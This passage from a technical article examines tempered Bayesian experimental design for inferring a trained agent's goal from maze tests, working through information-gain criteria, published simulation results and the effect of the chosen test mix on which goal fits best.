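Suppose an agent has one of two equally likely goals, and it takes a certain act with probability 0.9 under one goal and 0.1 under the other. At a power of 0.3, nature's best choice is to make the agent less consistent, so that these probabilities become 0.66 and 0.34. The tester can then learn only 0.07 bits. The distortion has a divergence of 0.31 bits, which adds 0.13 bits when weighted by 3/7, so the worst-case information gain is 0.21 bits after rounding. The Gibbs information gain is 0.07 bits because, for this symmetric test, it measures only what the tester learns, while the worst-case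 gain also includes how hard the test is to sabotage.

For linear regression with normal noise, Abdulsamad and colleagues show that the worst-case criterion and the revised Gibbs criterion both equal the standard gain computed with the assumed noise variance divided by η. In their other example, an experiment that divides participants between two groups, the worst-case criterion and the original Gibbs criterion gave different allocations at every tested power below 1.

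Abdulsamad and colleagues call the two earlier criteria ad hoc because neither follows from a single statement of what might be wrong. Barlas and colleagues reply that the worst-case approach yields only power likelihoods, so it can't accommodate a loss designed for a particular problem, such as outliers. Which objection matters more depends on the kind of error the tester expects. The game covers any error within the budget, but Kullback-Leibler divergence determines which errors fit within it, and this matters when a candidate assigns an act zero probability.

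### A penalty for uncertain gains

For powers near 1, Abdulsamad and colleagues derive a simpler formula:

worst-case information gain ≈ expected information gain − (1 − η)/2 × variance of the gain

The formula uses natural logarithms. The gain is the logarithm of the ratio of a goal's updated probability to its current one, and the variance is over the goals and outcomes that the tester's model predicts. The criterion therefore ranks a test higher than another with the same average gain if its gain varies less.

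In the test with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the answer points to the right goal nine times in ten and gains 0.85 bits, and it points to the wrong goal one time in ten and loses 2.32 bits. The variance of this gain is 0.43 squared nats. Lowering the power from 1 to 0.9 therefore reduces the test's value by about 0.03 bits.

The exact formula behaves similarly when the power is further from 1. It averages the gains from the outcomes so that small gains have more influence than large ones. At a power of 0.3, an outcome that gains one bit less than another counts about five times as much relative to its probability. This caution makes sense if the tester's estimate of the variance is right. But the tester calculates the variance from the same candidates that may be wrong, and a candidate with overconfident predictions can make a risky test look safe.

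### How an "impossible" act can reverse the ranking

An invented example with two equally likely goals shows the consequences. In test A, the agent performs an act with probability 0.9 under the first goal and 0.1 under the second. In test B, the act has probability 0.7 under the first goal and is impossible under the second. The last column shows test B with a 5% slip rate, which raises the act's probability under the second goal to 0.05. All test values are in bits.

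| Criterion | Test A | Test B | Test B with 5% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the criteria at power 1 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Forecast update tempered at 0.3, outcomes from the tester's model | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Gibbs information gain at 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Worst-case information gain at 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

At full power, test A is slightly better. At a power of 0.3, all three tempered criteria rank test B higher, and the Gibbs information gain scores it almost five times as high as test A. With the slip rate included, all three rank test A higher again.

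The reversal happens because a likelihood of zero stays zero when raised to a positive power. In test A, tempering makes both possible answers weaker evidence. An answer that would have moved the belief to 90:10 now moves it to 66:34, and its divergence falls from 0.53 bits to 0.07. In test B, the absence of the act also becomes weaker evidence, with a divergence of 0.02 bits instead of 0.22. But if the agent performs the act, the second goal's probability still drops to zero, and the tester still gains a full bit. This outcome provides 96% of test B's Gibbs information gain.

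Moderate tempering is enough to reverse the ranking of the two tests. Test B has the higher Gibbs information gain at any power below about 0.91, and the higher worst-case information gain below about 0.77. The variance formula explains the second threshold fairly well, predicting a switch at 0.74. Test B's variance is 0.23, compared with 0.43 for test A, because test B's conclusive answer is never misleading.

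In the game, nature can't raise the act's probability under the second goal above zero either, because the divergence from the tester's model would then be infinite and exceed any budget. Nature can only make the act rarer, and at a power of 0.3 it reduces the act's overall frequency from 35% to 11%. The worst case therefore leaves out the most damaging error, in which an agent with the second goal performs the "impossible" act anyway.

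Barlas and colleagues prove that, when losses are finite, the Gibbs information gain of every test approaches zero as the power does, so an experimenter who ignores the data expects to learn nothing. The same zero makes test B an exception, because the log loss of an impossible act is infinite. Its Gibbs information gain approaches one third of a bit as the power falls towards zero. Abdulsamad and colleagues state a finiteness condition for their corresponding result, which test B does not meet. Test B's worst-case information gain still falls to zero, because the agent might not perform the act under either goal. If one goal made the act certain and the other made it impossible, the test would be worth one bit at every power under both criteria.

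### Why every prediction needs a floor

Preferring test B is reasonable if the second goal really rules out the act, because seeing the act is then conclusive evidence against that goal and there is no reason to discount it. But a tester of a trained agent can rarely be sure that the act's probability under that goal is zero.

If the agent does have the second goal but slips 5% of the time, twenty runs of test B have a 64% chance of permanently ruling out that goal, whatever the power. In test A, a misleading answer shifts the odds by a factor of only 9 at full power, or 1.9 at a power of 0.3, and later answers can reverse the shift. Tempering moves the tester from test A to test B, where it offers no protection against a wrong prediction. This effect is strongest at low powers, which a cautious tester would choose.

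The tester therefore needs a minimum probability for every act when choosing tests as well as when updating. The minimum needed depends on the criterion. With a power of 0.3, the worst-case information gain is again higher for test A once the second goal gives the act a probability of about 0.6%, but the Gibbs information gain is higher for test A only from about 3%. At 1%, which would be a natural minimum, the Gibbs information gain is still 0.11 bits for test B and 0.07 bits for test A.

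The tester should base the floor on how often the agent slips, which varies between agents. Mazes where all the candidate goals predict the same path can help estimate this rate, even though they can't distinguish the goals. The tester can also rank the tests twice, with the floor set at the lowest and then the highest plausible slip rate. If the best test changes, it makes sense to measure the slip rate before choosing a test.

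## What experiments with tempered test design have found

In simulations, tempered test design has often helped when outliers corrupted the data. But the benefit depends heavily on the tempering power, and much of it can come from the more cautious update rather than from better tests. Barlas and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using the Gibbs information gain to choose tests one at a time.

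### Four problems under three conditions

Barlas and colleagues used the following problems.

| Problem | Tests per run | Main value of η | Share of outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a straight line | 10 | 1 | 30% |
| Choose when to take blood after a dose of a drug | 5 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Infer an agent's preferences between baskets of goods | 10 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Locate two hidden signal sources | 30 | 0.4 | 30% |

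Each problem was run with a correct model, with outliers, and with the wrong noise. The outliers were a share of the readings, lowered by random amounts. In the wrong-noise condition, the random errors were larger than the model assumed or came from a distribution with a different shape.

The main baseline was standard adaptive testing, which chooses tests by expected information gain and updates by Bayes' rule. Another baseline, a method by Tang and colleagues, also uses a separate set of real observations to choose tests. With outliers, it did worse than the standard method on the line and the blood samples. Two hybrids used the Gibbs posterior, but one chose tests at random and the other chose them by the standard information gain.

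The main score was the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the predicted and true distributions of outcomes that is zero when they match. For the preference problem, the researchers used the root mean square error instead. Both scores measure the quality of predictions, and McLatchie, Fong and colleagues found that changing the power over a wide range has little effect on it. A goal tester cares more about whether the belief settles on the right goal, which these scores measure only indirectly.

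### Inferring preferences from ten choices

The preference problem is closest of the four to goal testing. In each test, a simulated agent compared two baskets, each with up to 100 units of three goods, and answered on a sliding scale from 0 to 1. The tester had to infer how much the agent valued each good, how readily it would trade one for another, and how sharply its answers responded to differences in value. The table gives the prediction error after ten answers, averaged over 50 runs.

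| How the tester chose tests and updated | Correct model | Outliers | Wrong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard information gain, Bayes' rule | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.346 |
| Gibbs information gain, power 0.6 | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.322 |
| Random tests, power 0.6 | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.354 |
| Standard information gain, power 0.6 | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.354 |

With outliers, the fully tempered method reduced the error by about a quarter compared with standard testing. That difference is about 2.5 times its standard error if the runs are independent. In the other two conditions, the difference between these methods was small enough that chance could easily explain it.

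The outliers all pushed the answers down, by at least half the scale where there was room. A lower power limits how far ten answers can pull the belief away from the prior, though it doesn't filter out such errors. Staying close to the prior helps here because Barlas and colleagues drew the agent's true preferences from it.

Tempering could protect less as the number of tests grows. Suppose the maze agent takes the cheese path 80% of the time, but 40% of the records show the corner whatever the agent did. The recorded rate of cheese answers is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, so "reach the corner" fits the records slightly better. With enough records, a posterior tempered with any fixed power above zero would concentrate on "reach the corner".

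Random tests did almost as well as the Gibbs information gain in the outlier condition, and they took about 40% less computing time. At a power of 0.8, random tests had the lowest error in all three conditions. The Gibbs criterion may therefore help mostly by avoiding the baskets that the standard criterion would choose. The comparison doesn't include random tests with Bayes' rule at full weight, so it is unclear how much tempering contributed.

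The results with a correct model are also puzzling, because the standard criterion should do well there but did no better than random tests. This may be partly because Barlas and colleagues approximated the posterior by treating the unknowns as independent, and searched for the best baskets using noisy estimates of each test's value.

### When tempering did harm

In the drug problem, the tester took blood from each of five patients at a chosen time within 24 hours of a dose. At a power of 0.2, five readings count as one. With a correct model, the power posterior's predictions ended at a distance of 0.264 from the truth, compared with 0.111 for Bayes' rule. With outliers, the distances were close, at 0.499 for the power posterior and 0.516 for Bayes' rule. When the model was wrong, the power posterior's predictions got worse as readings came in, which Barlas and colleagues attribute to an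 unsuitable power.

Milder tempering worked better. At a power of 0.8, the distance was 0.096 with a correct model, 0.511 with outliers and 0.223 with the wrong noise, each slightly lower than with the standard method.

Whether a power of 0.2 does better than Bayes' rule also depends on the score. With outliers, its average log loss was lower (3.24 compared with 4.37), but its root mean square error was higher (2.31 compared with 1.92). A spread-out prediction gives surprising outcomes more probability, but values drawn from it are typically further from the truth.

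Tempering did even worse in the straight-line problem, where the prior was badly wrong. The prior put the slope and intercept near zero, with a standard deviation of 1, but their true values were between 3 and 10 in absolute value. A low power kept the belief close to that prior for longer. The table shows the distance from the true distribution after ten tests.

| Power | Correct model | Outliers | Wrong noise |
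|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 0.134 | 0.548 | 0.162 |
| 0.8 | 0.189 | 0.571 | 0.177 |
| 0.4 | 0.404 | 0.688 | 0.354 |

Score matching at η = 1 did better than Bayes' rule on the same problem, even when the model was correct (0.081 without any protection against outliers). For normal noise, unweighted score matching at η = 1 equals a power likelihood with a power of 2 divided by the noise variance. This power was 1.4, 2 and 3.1 for the three lines in the experiment, so the method gave each observation more weight than Bayes' rule does. That extra weight, rather than the robustness of the loss, probably explains the better result, because it moved the posterior away from the bad prior faster.

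A goal tester would have to decide how much to trust the prior before choosing a low power. Even odds between two candidate goals are a natural starting point, but they aren't evidence that either goal is close to the truth.

### Better updates or better tests?

The hybrids help separate the effect of a robust update from the effect of a robust choice of tests. The table below gives the error with outliers, measured as root mean square error for preferences and as distance between distributions for the rest. The Gibbs posterior uses a power of 0.6 for preferences and weighted score matching for the rest.

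| Problem | Standard tests, Bayes' rule | Standard criterion, Gibbs posterior | Random tests, Gibbs posterior | Gibbs criterion, Gibbs posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.548 | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.480 |
| Blood samples | 0.516 | 0.399 | 0.424 | 0.367 |
| Preferences | 0.205 | 0.189 | 0.155 | 0.150 |
| Signal sources | 0.124 | 0.051 | 0.065 | 0.039 |

Changing only the update produced 78% of the total improvement for the blood samples and 86% for the signal sources. The further gain from the Gibbs criterion was more than three standard errors for the blood samples, but less than one for the signal sources and the straight line. Preferences were the only case where most of the improvement came from the choice of tests.

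Even the clear result for the blood samples depended on η. At η = 0.6 instead of 0.2, the Gibbs criterion with score matching ended at a distance of 0.794. The same posterior reached 0.643 with the standard criterion and 0.592 with random tests, while standard testing throughout reached 0.516. With the wrong weight, the robust loss did worse than no robustness, and choosing tests to suit that loss increased the distance further.

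For the blood samples, Barlas and colleagues also plotted how the value of a test varied with its timing under a fixed prior. Under the standard criterion, the best times were between 15 and 20 hours after the dose. Tempering the likelihood with a power of 0.4 kept them in that range, but replacing the likelihood with weighted score matching moved them to between 22 and 24 hours.

In another comparison, they gave each update the same straight-line data, collected by standard adaptive testing. With outliers, weighted score matching reached a distance of 0.503 on these data, compared with 0.480 when it used tests chosen by the Gibbs criterion. They conclude that tests chosen for Bayes' rule are not the best ones for a Gibbs posterior, but the difference between the two distances is smaller than the standard error of either.

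They also compared the Gibbs information gain with the criterion of Overstall and colleagues on the straight line. The Gibbs information gain did slightly better in all three conditions, by at most 1.6 standard errors. However, they used the assumed model as the designer distribution, which removes the main source of robustness in the method of Overstall and colleagues.

Low powers also make the Gibbs information gain harder to estimate by simulation. In the straight-line problem, 10,000 simulated outcomes gave an effective sample size of about 9,700 at a power of 0.8 but only 3,200 at 0.4. A tester with a few candidate goals and a few possible answers can avoid this problem by calculating the gain exactly, as a sum over all the outcomes.

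### Results for the worst-case criterion

Abdulsamad and colleagues simulated 10,000 experiments on each of two problems simple enough to solve exactly. In the first, the tester estimated a straight line from measurements whose errors were more extreme than the normal noise the model assumed. In the second, an A/B test, the tester divided subjects between two groups and estimated each group's success rate. The model assumed that every subject in a group had that rate, but in each experiment the group's actual rate deviated from it at random.

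In both problems, the standard posterior's coverage was much too low. Lowering the power brought coverage closer to the stated level, and in some cases above it. The table shows the root mean square error of the estimates for random tests and for the tests that the worst-case criterion ranks highest at each power.

| Power | Line, random tests | Line, best tests | A/B test, random split | A/B test, best split |
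|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 0.487 | 0.591 | 0.256 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| 0.237 | 0.522 | 0.253 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| 0.115 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

For the line, good tests reduced the error far more than tempering did. Without tempering, good tests reduced the error by 62%, and adding tempering reduced it by only another 4%. With random tests, tempering reduced the error by about a third.

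For the A/B test, choosing the split at full power hardly helped, but combining it with a power of 0.115 reduced the error by a third, from 0.106 to 0.071. The error rose again at a power of 0.056. Tempering suits this setup because subjects in the same group share a deviation and so provide less independent evidence than the model assumes. The simulation also drew the true rates from the tester's prior, so a belief that stayed close to the prior was rarely far wrong.

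Abdulsamad and colleagues compared their worst-case criterion with the original, unnormalized Gibbs information gain in an A/B test with 100 subjects. At full power, the two criteria assigned 41 and 42 subjects to group A. At a power of 0.278, the worst-case criterion assigned 18 and the Gibbs criterion 42. At 0.147 and below, the worst-case criterion assigned none, while the Gibbs criterion assigned 39 at 0.147 and 30 at the lowest power tested.

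Part of this difference may come from the missing normalization, which favors tests with many possible outcomes. Splitting everyone into groups of 39 and 61 allows 2,480 possible pairs of success counts, while putting all 100 in one group allows 101 possible counts.

Despite these very different splits, the errors at 0.147 were similar, at 0.071 for the worst-case criterion and 0.076 for the Gibbs criterion. The worst-case tester had the lower error even though it learned nothing about group A, because the prior already predicted that group's rate well. Someone testing an agent's goals by the same criterion might run every test in one kind of maze and rely on the prior for the others.

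In a separate experiment, Abdulsamad and colleagues searched for the best test when each test's value had to be estimated by simulation. In a regression with ten unknowns, a simple search fell about 10% short of the best possible value. They reduced this gap to about 2% by choosing the test at random, with higher probabilities for tests that scored well. The gap was similar at every power, including 1, so it came from noisy estimates rather than from a wrong model.

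### Designs that allow for a wrong curve

Overstall and colleagues mostly compared designs by their calculated expected value, without checking an analysis against an outside truth. In their example with three variables and 16 runs, the design that allows for the assumed curve being wrong was 85% as efficient as the standard design under the standard criterion. Under the Gibbs criterion, the standard design was 69% as efficient when the weight on the data had its own prior. When the weight came from repeated runs, the standard design was useless because it had no repeated runs.

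In another example, the outcomes were counts, and the standard analysis assumed that the variance of each count equals its mean. The designer distribution allowed the variance to be up to five times the mean, and allowed the mean to depart from the assumed curve at every setting. The standard design put its runs at the extremes of the range, while the Gibbs design also put some in the interior, where a wrong curve would be easier to detect.

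In a third example, the outcome was the time until an event. The standard design assumed a particular form for how the risk changes over time, while the Gibbs design used a loss that doesn't need this assumption. This robustness can greatly reduce efficiency in small experiments. When the assumed form was right, the Gibbs design was only 27% as efficient as the standard one with ten runs and 68% as efficient with fifty.

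Overstall and colleagues conclude that a designer loses less information by avoiding strong assumptions that are true than by making strong assumptions that are false. Their account of the count example seems to suggest the opposite, because the gap between the designs was larger under the criterion that takes the standard assumptions as true. But the two criteria use different scales, so the gaps are hard to compare.

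They also simulated 1,000 data sets at each of several sizes, from 20 to 200 runs, to check two ways of setting the weight. When they set the weight from repeated runs, the coverage of 95% intervals approached 95% as the data sets grew. When they gave the weight a prior, the intervals stayed too wide, because the method counted errors in the assumed curve as noise.

### Errors the simulations leave out

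None of these three studies tests a trained agent whose goal is missing from the list. Barlas and colleagues deliberately limited their experiments to outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, and kept the right formula for how outcomes depend on the unknown quantities. Abdulsamad and colleagues also changed only the random variation. In both studies, every unknown had a true value that the tester could in principle recover, but neither candidate goal is right for the 60% maze agent. Overstall and colleagues allowed the formula to be wrong, but they judged their designs mainly against the same designer distribution they had used to choose them.

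The problems were also small, and the unknowns were numbers rather than separate hypotheses, so the results don't show how often tempering keeps a tester from becoming nearly certain of a wrong hypothesis. Only Barlas and colleagues chose each test after seeing the earlier answers, for at most 30 tests. All three studies fixed the number of tests or subjects in advance, so they don't show whether tempering helps a tester who stops once the odds look decisive.

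## When the best-fitting goal depends on the tests chosen

If an agent's choices depend on the setting, the goal that best fits its behavior can depend on which settings the tester picks. The cheese-seeking agent's choices depended on the maze, and Mini and colleagues suspected that four properties of a maze influenced them. Peli reanalyzed the agent's behavior to separate properties that tend to occur together, and found strong evidence for the influence of two and weak evidence for a third. The apparent influence of the fourth was a statistical artifact. The agent's 71.4% success rate therefore applies to one mix of mazes, and another mix could have given a different rate.

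### One agent, two conclusions

Suppose the agent takes the cheese path 70% of the time in near mazes, where the cheese is close to the decision square, and 30% of the time in far mazes. The goal "reach the cheese" still gives the cheese path a probability of 0.8 in every maze, near or far, and the other candidate goal still gives it 0.2. Each answer moves the log odds on "reach the cheese" two bits up or down, so on average they rise by 0.8 bits per near maze and fall by 0.8 bits per far maze.

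| Share of near mazes | Average rate of taking the cheese path | Change in log odds per test, full power | Change at a power of 0.29 | Best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | +0.80 bits | +0.23 bits | cheese |
| 75% | 60% | +0.40 | +0.12 | cheese |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 25% | 40% | −0.40 | −0.12 | corner |
| 0% | 30% | −0.80 | −0.23 | corner |

If three quarters of the mazes are near, fifty tests typically give odds of a million to one for "reach the cheese". If only one quarter are near, fifty tests typically give the same odds for "reach the corner". Raising the likelihood to a power below one slows the shift toward either goal but doesn't reverse it.

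A tester who maximizes expected information gain has no reason to run both kinds of maze. Each candidate makes the same predictions in near and far mazes, so the expected gain is the same for both at every power, and a trivial difference can break the tie. If the tester had written 0.82 and 0.18 for far mazes, those mazes would look slightly more informative whatever the current belief. An adaptive tester would then run only far mazes and conclude that the agent wants the corner. If the same change were made to near mazes instead, the tester would conclude that the agent wants the cheese.

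### How a power can still change the winner

A power can change which tests the tester runs, even though it can't change which goal a given series of tests favors. Suppose the tester has 20 near mazes ready, moves on to far mazes only after using them up, and stops when 99% sure of either goal. At full power, stopping requires four more answers for one goal than for the other. The tester usually stops after about nine near mazes, and settles on "reach the cheese" in 92% of series.

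At a power of 0.29, the tester needs a surplus of twelve. The near mazes usually run out before the surplus gets that large. The far mazes then reverse it, and in 71% of series the tester concludes that the goal is "reach the corner". This conclusion is no better than the other one, because far mazes now dominate the record. But the record covers both settings, so a tester who sorted the answers by distance would see the shift.

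The safe-power condition also fails for this agent. In far mazes, where the cheese rate is 30%, the inequality used earlier for "reach the cheese" holds only for powers between −0.61 and 0, so no positive power is safe. In near mazes, every power up to 0.61 is safe. If a tester chose a power of 0.29 in near mazes and then moved to far mazes, the tempered likelihood ratio in favor of "reach the corner" would grow by an average of 25% per test.

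### When adaptive tests do worse than random ones

Sloman and colleagues call the resulting error active learning bias, meaning the extra loss, on the settings the experimenter cares about, that comes from learning on an unrepresentative set of tests. In one of their simulations, the experimenter fitted a straight line to a curved relation and wanted good predictions across the whole range from 0 to 100. Across 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 tests each, adaptive testing ended with worse predictions than random testing. When the model had the right form, both methods reached the same accuracy, and adaptive testing got there faster.

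In this kind of regression, the best next test depends only on the model and the earlier tests, not on their results. The tester would therefore choose the same tests even if every result contradicted the straight line.

The bias disappeared when the model assumed ten times as much noise. This could have happened because the noisier model chose better tests or because it made vaguer predictions. To find out, Sloman and colleagues gave the noisier model the tests that the original model had chosen. The bias fell by almost the same amount, so nearly all of the benefit came from the vaguer predictions.

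The result has limited implications for tempering. When the tester assumes more noise, each candidate's predictions become less confident, so a wrong candidate is penalized less when its predictions fail. A power posterior spreads belief over more candidates but leaves each candidate's predictions unchanged. With enough data and a fixed power, it still settles on the line that best fits the chosen tests, which predicts as badly as before in the settings the tester neglected.

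Sloman and colleagues found the same bias in a simulation closer to goal testing, in which an experimenter inferred people's preferences from their choices about gambles. Each of 200 gambles offered a chance of a gain and otherwise a loss, and the person could decline it. The experimenter assumed that people maximize expected utility. When the simulated people did so, the experimenter learned faster with adaptive testing than with random testing. When they instead followed prospect theory, which describes such choices better, adaptive testing led to systematically worse predictions.

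### Correcting the mix of tests

Tang and colleagues break the prediction error into parts to see which ones the choice of tests can affect. Averaged over the settings that matter, the squared error is the sum of:

1. the squared error of the best available candidate
2. the squared distance between what the tester learned and that candidate
3. twice the average product of the two differences, with their signs.

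For example, suppose the tester estimates a single rate of taking the cheese path and cares equally about near and far mazes. The best single estimate is 50%, which is wrong by 20 percentage points in both settings and contributes 400 squared points. If three quarters of the tests are near mazes, the tester's estimate is 60% instead, which adds another 100. The third part is zero because the products cancel between the two settings.

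In nonlinear models, the third part can be positive or negative. Tang and colleagues call tests de-amplifying if the learning error they cause partly offsets the model's own error. They propose two ways to choose tests. The simpler one multiplies the expected information gain by a factor that favors tests that bring the overall mix closer to the target mix. The other adds a second factor, which favors tests where the current prediction differs from that of a stand-in for the best candidate. Since the best candidate is unknown, an algorithm trains the stand-in to fit the data while still differing from the current prediction.

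Tang and colleagues tried both methods on polynomial regression, finding hidden signal sources and choosing blood-sampling times. When the model was wrong, the version with both factors had the lowest error in all three. In the last two, its tests were also less representative than any other method's, so matching the target mix can't explain the whole improvement. The regression result is harder to interpret, but the gain probably came from learning a better line, because the wrong model was a straight line, for which the third part of the error should be zero.

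A tester can also correct an unbalanced mix afterwards by reweighting the answers, a standard technique that Tang and colleagues cite. Suppose three quarters of the tests were near mazes but the tester cares equally about both kinds. Each answer from a near maze then gets a weight of 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, and each answer from a far maze gets a weight of 0.5/0.25, or 2. The average change in log odds becomes zero, as it would with an even mix. If the tester instead wants near mazes to count for one quarter of the mix, the weights are one third and 3, and the reweighted evidence favors "reach the corner".

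These weights work like a separate power for each kind of maze, so they can change which goal fits best, which a single power can't do. They work only if the tester has run some mazes of every kind. The tester also has to specify a target mix, and may not know which settings the agent will meet in use.

### Informative tests that do harm

Callahan and Catanach (2026) show in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* that a test ranked as highly informative can be worse than no test. They measure this with the expected generalized information gain, which Catanach and Das (2023) introduced in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*. For a list of goals, it is the average change, under the agent's real behavior, in the logarithm of the right goal's probability. Like the criterion of Overstall and colleagues, it can be negative.

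Suppose the shifting agent wants the cheese but often gives up when the cheese is far away. "Reach the cheese" is then the right answer, although its predictions are wrong. At even odds, the tester expects to gain 0.28 bits from either kind of maze. A near maze gains 0.7 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or 0.08 bits, on average. A far maze loses 0.72 bits on average, because 70% of the results move the belief the wrong way. If the tester had used probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18 for far mazes instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the far maze would rank first because its expected gain would be higher, even though it moves the belief away from the right answer on average.

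At a power of 0.29, the loss in a far maze shrinks to 0.15 bits. No positive power turns it into a gain, because giving these answers any weight moves the belief in the wrong direction more often than the right one.

Such cases violate Blackwell monotonicity, a basic principle of experimental design under which adding noise to an experiment's results can never make it more useful. But if someone secretly replaced the answers from the far mazes with coin flips, the tester would lose only 0.32 bits per test. Callahan and Catanach propose other principles for comparing experiments when the model is wrong. They prove that the generalized gain satisfies these principles and add a measure that penalizes errors in the model instead of errors in the inference.

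Tempering doesn't break the principle by itself. In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) study rules for acting on data that depend only on the correct posterior. They prove that more information never hurts under such a rule exactly when its expected loss is a concave function of that posterior, meaning that the loss at an average of two beliefs is at least the average of their losses. If the list of goals is right and the prior is even, a tester who tempers and scores the belief by log loss has an expected loss of

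η × (entropy of the correct posterior) + log(sum of its probabilities, each raised to the power η)

Both terms are concave for powers up to 1, so a better test still helps on average. This argument covers only log loss. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows that someone who always prefers more information, and can always exploit it in some decision, must be a Bayesian.

Harmful tests can rank highly because expected information gain rewards confident predictions. Saravanan, Knowles and colleagues (2026) show in *DiffBED* that the calculated gain exceeds the true gain partly because the model's predictions are overconfident, and that this overconfidence varies from test to test. Maximizing the calculated gain therefore favors tests where the model is overconfident. In one experiment, the method searched for a suspect's face by choosing images for an eyewitness to compare. When it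 only maximized the calculated gain, it produced meaningless pixel noise, and after 50 rounds the belief had concentrated on a wrong face.

### The test a greedy tester never runs

In the extreme case, a tester who always picks the most informative experiment never finds the model's error. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), gives an example with two experiments. The model correctly describes the first, whose result depends on an unknown number that the tester wants to learn. For the second, every version of the model predicts an average result of zero, but the true average is different. Since the second experiment can't distinguish the versions, its expected information gain is exactly zero. The first always has some expected information gain left, so the tester runs it forever.

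The maze tester faces the same problem when the cheese is in the corner itself. Suppose both candidates give the shared path a probability of 0.8, but the agent takes it only 30% of the time because it is pursuing something else. A short series of these mazes would cast doubt on the whole list of candidates, but the tester has no reason to run them because they don't help tell the two candidates apart.

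No power changes this, and the proof takes two lines:

1. If every candidate gives an answer the same probability q, tempering multiplies every goal's weight by the same q^η, which cancels when the weights are rescaled to add up to one.
2. The belief is therefore the same after every possible answer as before the test, so the expected gain is zero at every power.

The same argument applies to a Gibbs posterior whenever all candidates have equal losses. The worst-case information gain of Abdulsamad and colleagues is also zero, because their formula reduces to the logarithm of 1.

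Catanach and Das propose a criterion, expected discriminatory information, that does give such tests a value. It is the divergence of the answers predicted by an alternative model from those predicted by the current one. If the alternative is an agent that takes the shared path 30% of the time, a maze with the cheese in the corner scores 0.84 bits.

Choosing tests by this criterion means learning less about the existing candidates. Catanach and Das considered a sensor attached to a weight on a spring, where the model might have missed a second weight. Measuring only velocity gave the most information under the assumed model, but a mix of position and velocity was better at revealing the hidden weight. They averaged over alternatives with different spring stiffnesses instead of assuming a single one.

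### Rejecting the whole list

Ma and colleagues also give a test for deciding when to abandon the list. Before each observation, the tester fixes a prediction from some alternative. The evidence against the list is then

(probability of all the answers under the alternative's predictions) ÷ (highest probability that any one candidate gives to all the answers)

The tester rejects the list once this ratio reaches a limit set in advance. With a limit of 40, a list that contains the right candidate has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being rejected. This holds even if the tester uses earlier answers to choose each test and each alternative prediction, as long as the tester fixes both before the next answer arrives.

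How quickly the evidence grows depends on the mix of tests, because one candidate has to account for all the answers. In a two-experiment example by Ma and colleagues, the model can fit either experiment alone by adjusting one number, so neither alone gives evidence against it. If a share w of the tests use the first experiment, the evidence per test is 2w(1 − w), which is greatest when the two experiments are used equally often.

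The shifting agent is similar. Suppose the alternative correctly predicts rates of 70% and 30%. With only near mazes, "reach the cheese" fits almost as well, so the evidence against the list grows by 0.04 bits per test and takes about 130 tests to reach the limit of 40. An even mix of near and far mazes gives 0.44 bits per test and needs about 20 tests. The mix that leaves the two candidates tied is thus the best for showing that both are wrong. A tester who doesn't know the rates could estimate them separately for near and far mazes from the earlier answers, which would take somewhat longer.

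Ma and colleagues tested their approach on simulated physical systems that included a mechanism missing from the starting model. The test wrongly rejected an adequate model in 2.1% of cases. It rejected models with a clearly detectable error in 93.9% of cases, after a median of 7.8 experiments, and models with a weakly detectable error in 80.5%, after a median of 15.6.

### Should the tester repair the list instead?

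These results support a strong objection to tempering, which is that weakening the evidence leaves the wrong candidates in place. If the list of candidate goals is wrong, the tester should find the missing goal. Sloman and colleagues also advise users of adaptive testing to check first that the model has the right form, and suggest assuming more noise or adding exploratory tests if they can't ensure this.

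In the example, the tester can fix the problem by adding a third goal, "reach the cheese if it is near, otherwise the corner", which gives the cheese path a probability of 0.8 in near mazes and 0.2 in far ones. This goal fits best in every mix that includes both kinds of maze. Adding it also restores the safe-power condition, since any power up to 0.61 is safe in every maze when measured against the new goal. The tester can then choose mazes adaptively without losing the guarantee.

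Knowing what to add is difficult. Ma and colleagues trained a system to propose a change to the model together with an experiment that would show whether the change was needed. Given up to 32 experiments, it recovered the missing mechanism in 89.5% of 400 new cases, compared with 79.5% for a method that used the same rejection test but chose changes and experiments separately. However, the system could only combine mechanisms from a library supplied in advance, and a tester has no comparable library of everything an agent might want. When the supplied library couldn't express the true mechanism, the system correctly reported this in 88% of cases and accepted a wrong model in 5.5%.

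Saravanan and colleagues argue that better predictions alone won't solve the problem when tests have many adjustable features. A model is unlikely to be accurate for every possible test, and a search for the most informative test can exploit even small errors. They instead restrict the search to realistic tests, where they expect the model to be more reliable. This is risky when testing an agent's goals, because unusual settings may be where the agent acts on a goal the tester didn't list.

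The tester may still need to temper the posterior after a successful repair. In the maze example, the new candidate assigns a probability of 0.8 to the agent following its rule, but the agent follows it only 70% of the time. The tester would still overstate the odds by using the likelihood at full power, and a power of 0.61 would correct them.

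## Methods for choosing the tempering level

Statisticians have proposed several ways to choose the power from data, and the results can differ widely because the methods have different aims. SafeBayes chooses the power so that the resulting belief keeps losses low as the data arrive. Other methods choose it to learn the right amount from each observation, to give intervals the right coverage, or to predict new data well. For example, if the 60% agent has given a goal tester 30 cheese answers and 20 corner answers, the largest safe power is 0.29.

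### Matching the expected information

Holmes and Walker set the power so that two imagined experimenters expect to learn the same amount from one more observation. One uses Bayes' rule on data that come from the best-fitting version of the model. The other uses a power posterior on data from the real world.

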